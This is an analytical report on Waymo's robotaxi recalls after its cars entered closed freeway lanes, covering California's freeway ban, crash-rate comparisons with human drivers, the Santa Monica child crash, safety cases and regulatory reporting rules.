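Waymo did not specify in its filing on the Bay Area events whether the system gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It also did not identify the other hazards, and the form's space for the cause is blank. Waymo's school bus filing was more informative because Waymo named the conflicting goals and the software release involved.

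Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said that lanes were merging around the car and that it sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The planner may have sped the car up to get it clear of merging traffic, or the car may not have recognised the construction zone.

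### The June remedy

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The first version of the filing, dated 17 June, only promises improvements. The amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, dated 2 July, lists what Waymo changed:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- The planner gives construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards.
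- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- The car responds better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in such a zone.
- Waymo identifies planned construction zones better, and remote staff can do more to help a car that enters one.

Waymo therefore addressed both possible causes. This was a sensible precaution, but most of the changes work only if the car detects that it might be in a construction zone. If it doesn't, those changes won't make it slow down or give the zone more priority.

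Slowing down also matters for remote assistance. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 miles per hour (113 kilometres per hour). At that speed, a car travels more than 150 metres in the five seconds a person might need to understand the scene and answer.

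Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June, began returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. News reports date the return later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on 29 July, and Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* describes a gradual return in late July. The filing is the better source for when the cars first went back. The later date may be when paying passengers could use freeways again, which would fit a staged release.

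The amended filing shows that every car received the new software, but not that the software worked. It contains no replay results and does not give the number of closures the cars passed safely before the wider return.

### Eleven more events

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents that Rivers summarises. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures. On 6 November, Waymo changed the limits on where its cars could drive, to make such events less likely. Three days later, three more cars entered construction areas marked with cones.

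According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also describes three cars entering a construction zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame, but dates this to 5 November. If both dates are right, the Burlingame entries are among the first eight events, and three other cars caused the events of 9 November. If one date is wrong, both accounts may describe the same cars. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds that the Burlingame cars entered on separate occasions, so they may not have been following one another.

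On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. If it had got past, it could have reached people who believed the road was empty.

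On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest events had followed both an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The order became public on 17 November. That day, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide, affecting service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

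The national pause may have started earlier. Tiền Phong reports that all 4,488 vehicles in the second recall had an interim remedy by 11 November, and Rivers describes that remedy as keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo filed the second recall, 26E086, on 19 November. It covers the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Hawkins told KJZZ that Waymo had already updated its fleet to fix the freeway problems, but the completed update was for the separate recall over police hand signals. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes. On 2 December, Tiền Phong reported no remedy beyond the interim measure.

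### Waymo's account

Waymo says the closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times. The company describes the November recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. It says it is working with the DMV and will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

As with the school buses, the absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety because there were only 11 events. The danger of each entry would depend on whether workers were in the lane and how fast the car was going.

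Calling the circumstances unusual is also a weak defence for a large fleet, because thousands of cars will often meet closed lanes even if any one car may rarely do so. In a July letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, a federal regulator made a similar point about emergency scenes, writing that they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

### Why the failures came back

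An increase in freeway driving could explain some of the new events even if the June remedy helped. Suppose a fix reduces failures from one in 500 closures to one in 2,000, but the number of closures the cars meet rises from 2,000 to 20,000. Failures would then rise from four to ten. Waymo expanded its freeway service to Austin in September, and the number of recalled vehicles grew by 16 per cent between the two filings, although some of the added cars may not have used freeways. More driving cannot be the whole explanation, because it only gives a remaining fault more chances to appear.

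A later software change may have introduced a new cause. The count reported for the second recall includes 11 events in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but none in the 98 days before that, from the first return to freeways to the end of September. A new release in early autumn could have caused this pattern, just as the release of August 2025 exposed the conflict behind the school bus violations. But Waymo may have driven much less on freeways in the summer, or it may have left earlier events out of the count. Neither the timing nor the published accounts identify a faulty release.

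The public record better supports a third explanation, that the June remedy was too narrow. The DMV describes the May and November incursions as similar, and in both months cars drove into construction areas marked with cones. Waymo also broadened its description of the defect, from freeway construction zones in June to closed freeway lanes in general in the November recall.

The traffic break shows how a narrow fix could miss a related case. Waymo had improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles when the cars detected a possible construction zone. A line of police cars weaving across an open freeway is not a construction zone, so that improvement may never have taken effect. A list of planned closures would not have helped either, because police can start a traffic break without notice.

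Phil Koopman thinks Waymo's move to end-to-end AI has left its cars vulnerable to small details, such as a gap between two cones, according to Clubic's summary of his interview with The Verge. This could explain why correcting known cases did not prevent new ones, but Koopman is inferring this from outside the company, and Waymo describes its design as only partly end-to-end.

The sequence of repairs is stronger evidence than any of these technical explanations that Waymo had not dealt with the whole problem. The company introduced mitigations after the April events, new software in June and tighter limits on 6 November, and its cars entered closed lanes again after each change. The public record does not establish whether the same internal fault caused every event. School bus violations also continued after an update meant to stop them.

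Waymo could test the explanations by replaying the October and November events with its May software, its June remedy and the version the cars were using at the time. If the June version also drives into the closed lanes, the remedy was too narrow. If the June version stays out but the later one drives in, a change made in between probably undid the repair or introduced a new fault. To measure the effect of additional driving, Waymo would also need to count how many closed lanes its cars encountered each month and how many they entered.

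## Deciding whether a car is safe enough without a full explanation

A regulator may have to decide whether robotaxis can stay on the road before anyone knows why they drove into closed lanes. If the cars crash much less often than people do, a ban could put passengers at greater risk by sending them back to human drivers. But a regulator who relies on the crash record alone accepts that some faults will be discovered only after they hurt someone.

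### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human-driven cars in the same areas, using police records, and adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of fault, but leaves out freeways.

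| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts here were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals were calculated from those counts. The intervals treat the human benchmark rate as exact, so they account for random variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

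Waymo raises its figure for human drivers' injury crash rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This correction may be wrong, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

Waymo's own researchers made this comparison, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and outsiders can download the data. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in that study had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with drivers of newer cars with modern safety features.

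### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

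Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on the same kinds of roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

The results are less certain for individual cities and types of crash. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, so the rate for cyclist crashes could be anywhere from about 60 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

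The IIHS study is a preprint and is not fully independent. It had to use crash reports that the companies wrote. It also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage.

Those reports can influence how people and software interpret a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the reports by crash type. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles touched indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed events, and used the contact data instead to determine which vehicle hit the other.

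Jang's own comparison doesn't require mileage data because it uses only the share of crashes of each type. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up less than half as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. These results can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, but they fit the pattern in Waymo's figures.

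Empty cars also lower the number of injuries because nobody is inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. A smaller share of crashes injure someone when the vehicle is driverless than when a human is driving, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of that difference. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside its cars, and that its reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as its reduction in injuries, even though airbags fire in empty cars too. Given the airbag figures, empty seats probably don't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

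### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. In 2025 the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 (FOX 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, 2026).

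Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n. The same rule applies to encounters with closed lanes.

| Miles driven without a death | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 6.0 |
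| 100 million | 3.0 |
| 271 million | 1.1 |
| 294 million | 1.02 |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but that result is compatible with a death rate nearly six times the national rate. Their figures for human drivers imply about 1.1 fatal crash involvements over the same distance, so a fleet of average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

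For the full 271 million miles, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately. This does not mean there were no deaths. With none, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate for 2025. With one death it would be 1.7, and with three, one for each crash in the most serious category, it would be 2.9. None of these bounds would show that the cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

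The national rate is only a rough yardstick. It includes freeways and rural roads, whereas Waymo's figures come from city streets.

Even a much safer car could fail this test. A fleet whose true death rate was half the national rate for early 2026 would average 1.5 deaths in 294 million miles and have a 22 per cent chance of having none. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need about a year and a half to drive that far. The software will have changed many times by then, so a regulator cannot wait for a death rate before approving each new version.

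### What an average can hide

A low overall crash rate can hide a dangerous fault in one situation. At the rates Waymo reports, its cars would have 67 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and human drivers would have 377. Suppose a fault around school buses added ten crashes that each injured a child. No regulator would accept that fault, but Waymo's total would rise only to 77, and its cars would still have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 82 per cent without the fault.

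The known failures affect the average crash rate even less. The illegal passes of school buses and the entries into closed lanes caused no reported collisions, so they do not count toward it. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it would exclude the freeway events even if they had caused collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could therefore bar Waymo from freeways without contradicting the company's crash figures.

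A second problem is that the software keeps changing. Waymo's totals combine miles from many releases, including the one that exposed the school bus fault. The company says that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers often pool several versions of a safety technology. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's overall past effect, but a dangerous new release would barely change an average over 271 million miles until it had caused considerable harm.

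The record also comes from particular places. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new locations or for other companies. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow, while its driverless service has spread to 15. A good record in Phoenix is some evidence of how the cars will handle another dry city with wide streets, but poor evidence of how they will handle icy roads.

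Koopman argues that regulators should look at dangerous behaviour as well as crashes. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or to keep its cars out of the situations where the violations happened. He also proposes federal tests of how automated cars behave around school buses and at red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He thinks such tests would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road, though passing them would not prove that a car is safe.

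### Whether a car responds to the right reasons

A regulator could ask for more than a crash rate but less than a full explanation of the network. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, starts from two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires a car's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved. The "tracing" condition requires that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to particular people.

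Suryana interviewed experts about everyday situations in which the right manoeuvre is unclear, such as overtaking a cyclist. He then turned human reasons into a form that software can use. A supervising layer works alongside an existing planner and scores each candidate trajectory against the reasons of the people it affects. For example, the passenger may want to arrive on time, while the cyclist wants enough room.

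This approach suggests a practical way to test a car whose network nobody fully understands. Testers could change one reason for acting at a time and check whether the car responds as a sensible person would expect. For example, it should leave more room when a cyclist wobbles and slow down when children gather on the pavement. Testers can run these counterfactual tests without access to the network's internal features, because they only need to observe the car's behaviour.

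Passing them would not show why the car responded. A car might slow near children only because its map marks a school, and then drive too fast past a crowd of children at a park. Somebody also has to decide whose reasons count and how much. Suryana's driving simulator experiments could measure parts of the tracking condition from a car's behaviour, but not the tracing condition. A regulator would need to examine the company's organisation as well as its cars to find out who is responsible.

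### The case for relying on results

People get driving licences without explaining how their brains choose a manoeuvre, and their accounts of their own driving can be unreliable. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, gave investigators an account that conflicted with the car's records. A rule requiring a faithful explanation of every manoeuvre would hold cars to a standard that no human driver meets.

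Delay can also cause harm. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars would have about 310 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles on the same streets. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. A reader replying to Koopman's article made a similar argument, asking whether cars that are worse in a few rare cases are acceptable if many fewer people die overall.

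Koopman's comparison with licensing supports the opposite conclusion. A person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence. Their bad habit would also affect only one car, whereas a software fault can affect thousands at once. Regulators also know a lot about how people fail, such as by driving tired or drunk, but much less about how a new software release will fail.

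A regulator can often restrict cars in one situation, such as near school bus stops, and let them drive elsewhere, rather than allowing or banning them everywhere. To set such a restriction, the regulator needs to know what the failures have in common, so an explanation is most useful after a failure has recurred. It is much less useful for the millions of manoeuvres that nobody questions.

The human benchmark is also open to dispute. Teoh and colleagues point out that average human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car that beats that average improves on present traffic but may still drive less safely than a careful person.

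### The child in Santa Monica

The crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows how much can depend on that choice of benchmark. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It turned left and drove at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site.

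The nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran into the road. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The NTSB has not published an impact speed or determined a probable cause.

Waymo says its car hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school at under 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The comparison relies on a model that the company describes as peer-reviewed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). If both speeds are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 miles per hour.

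But the model compares reactions "in this same situation", which apparently includes the car's approach at 17 miles per hour. We can use Waymo's figures to estimate roughly how much a slower approach would have mattered. The car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before reaching her. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point, just as hard, from less than √253, or about 16 miles per hour, would have stopped before reaching her.

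At 15 miles per hour, the limit in the zone the car had just left, the same braking would therefore have prevented the collision. This assumes that the car was in the same place when the girl appeared and that Waymo's impact speed is right. The car was going 17, well below the limit where it hit her, so this doesn't show that it broke a rule. The crash may have happened because the car chose its speed poorly beforehand, even though it reacted well to the child. Waymo's comparison tests only the reaction.

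NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) focuses on the car's approach but also covers what the car did after the impact. To judge whether the car was cautious enough, investigators would need to know whether the planner took account of the school and the queue. They could replay the approach with the queue removed and with more children in view. If the planned speed stayed at 17 throughout, the planner was probably not slowing the car for either.

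### Safety cases

A company has to decide whether to release driving software before that software has a crash record. Many developers make this decision using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Waymo says its safety case includes a description of the system, the methods and measures it used to check the system, and the test results. The aim is to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", a standard that allows some risk.

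A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. For school buses, part of the argument might run as follows:

1. The car stays stopped for a school bus until its signals are off.
2. It does so because it recognises the signals, ranks waiting above clearing the way, and can get reliable help when it is unsure.
3. Tests with different buses, lighting and traffic support the claim about recognition. Replays support the claim about ranking, and measured error rates support the claim about remote staff.
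4. The company will restrict its cars if violations exceed a stated limit.

A reviewer looks for evidence that would defeat one of these claims. For example, the wrong answer a remote agent gave in January 2026 would count against the claim that remote help is reliable, even if the planner ranked its goals perfectly. The argument would also need new evidence after any release that changed the car's predictions, as the August 2025 release did.

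A good safety case does not require anyone to understand every number in a network. A developer can argue that an independent system will catch certain mistakes, or that tests cover the conditions in which the car will drive. But the developer usually writes the argument and chooses the tests, so a situation it never thinks of, such as a police traffic break, may be missing from a safety case that looks complete. Outside review helps, particularly if reviewers can propose their own tests and see failures as well as successes.

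### What the law requires

Five sets of rules show how much regulators ask companies to record, report and argue about safety. The California entries on reporting and argument are based on drafts the state published in 2025.

| Rules | Record | Report | Argue before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Not covered | Crashes above set thresholds | Nothing |
| California rules of April 2026 and related state law | Sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision | Crashes, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking | A safety case |
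| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Set events, such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests for remote help | Safety-critical events in service | That the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Data set by the conditions of approval | Information set by the conditions of approval | That the car can drive itself safely and legally |
| UN draft regulation on automated driving | Data about the system's operation | Safety-related events in service | A safety case |

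None of these rules includes a general requirement to explain why a car chose a particular manoeuvre. An event recorder may store when emergency braking began but not the scores that led to it. A safety case explains why the company expects the system to be safe, and a crash report describes what happened, but neither has to include the cause of the planner's choice.

The American order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Since June 2025 it has excluded many of the most minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA also require companies to report mileage, record who or what was driving immediately before impact, and stop companies from blacking out whole narratives. Jang found that in about 18 per cent of the reports on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative mentioned nothing that made the crash look serious enough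 to report to the police. The recommended changes would improve the statistics but would not explain the planner's decisions.

In addition to California's rules, a state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, so the state can count violations that cause no crash, but only those an officer sees.

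Under the British Act, safety principles must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than average driving. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so repeated violations can matter even if nobody is hurt. Companies commit an offence if they give false safety information or withhold safety information in certain circumstances, which helps protect against omissions like those in the Cruise case. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

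The UN regulation would let countries that apply it use common requirements. The UN's expert group on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote that June. Even on that timetable, the regulation could not take effect before early 2027.

Regulators can still demand an explanation in a particular case. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain each decision behind a possible school bus violation, and the British Act gives investigators powers to require information and interview people. But a company can answer only from the data it has kept, so investigators cannot get the rejected trajectories, the software version or the messages from remote staff if its cars did not store them.
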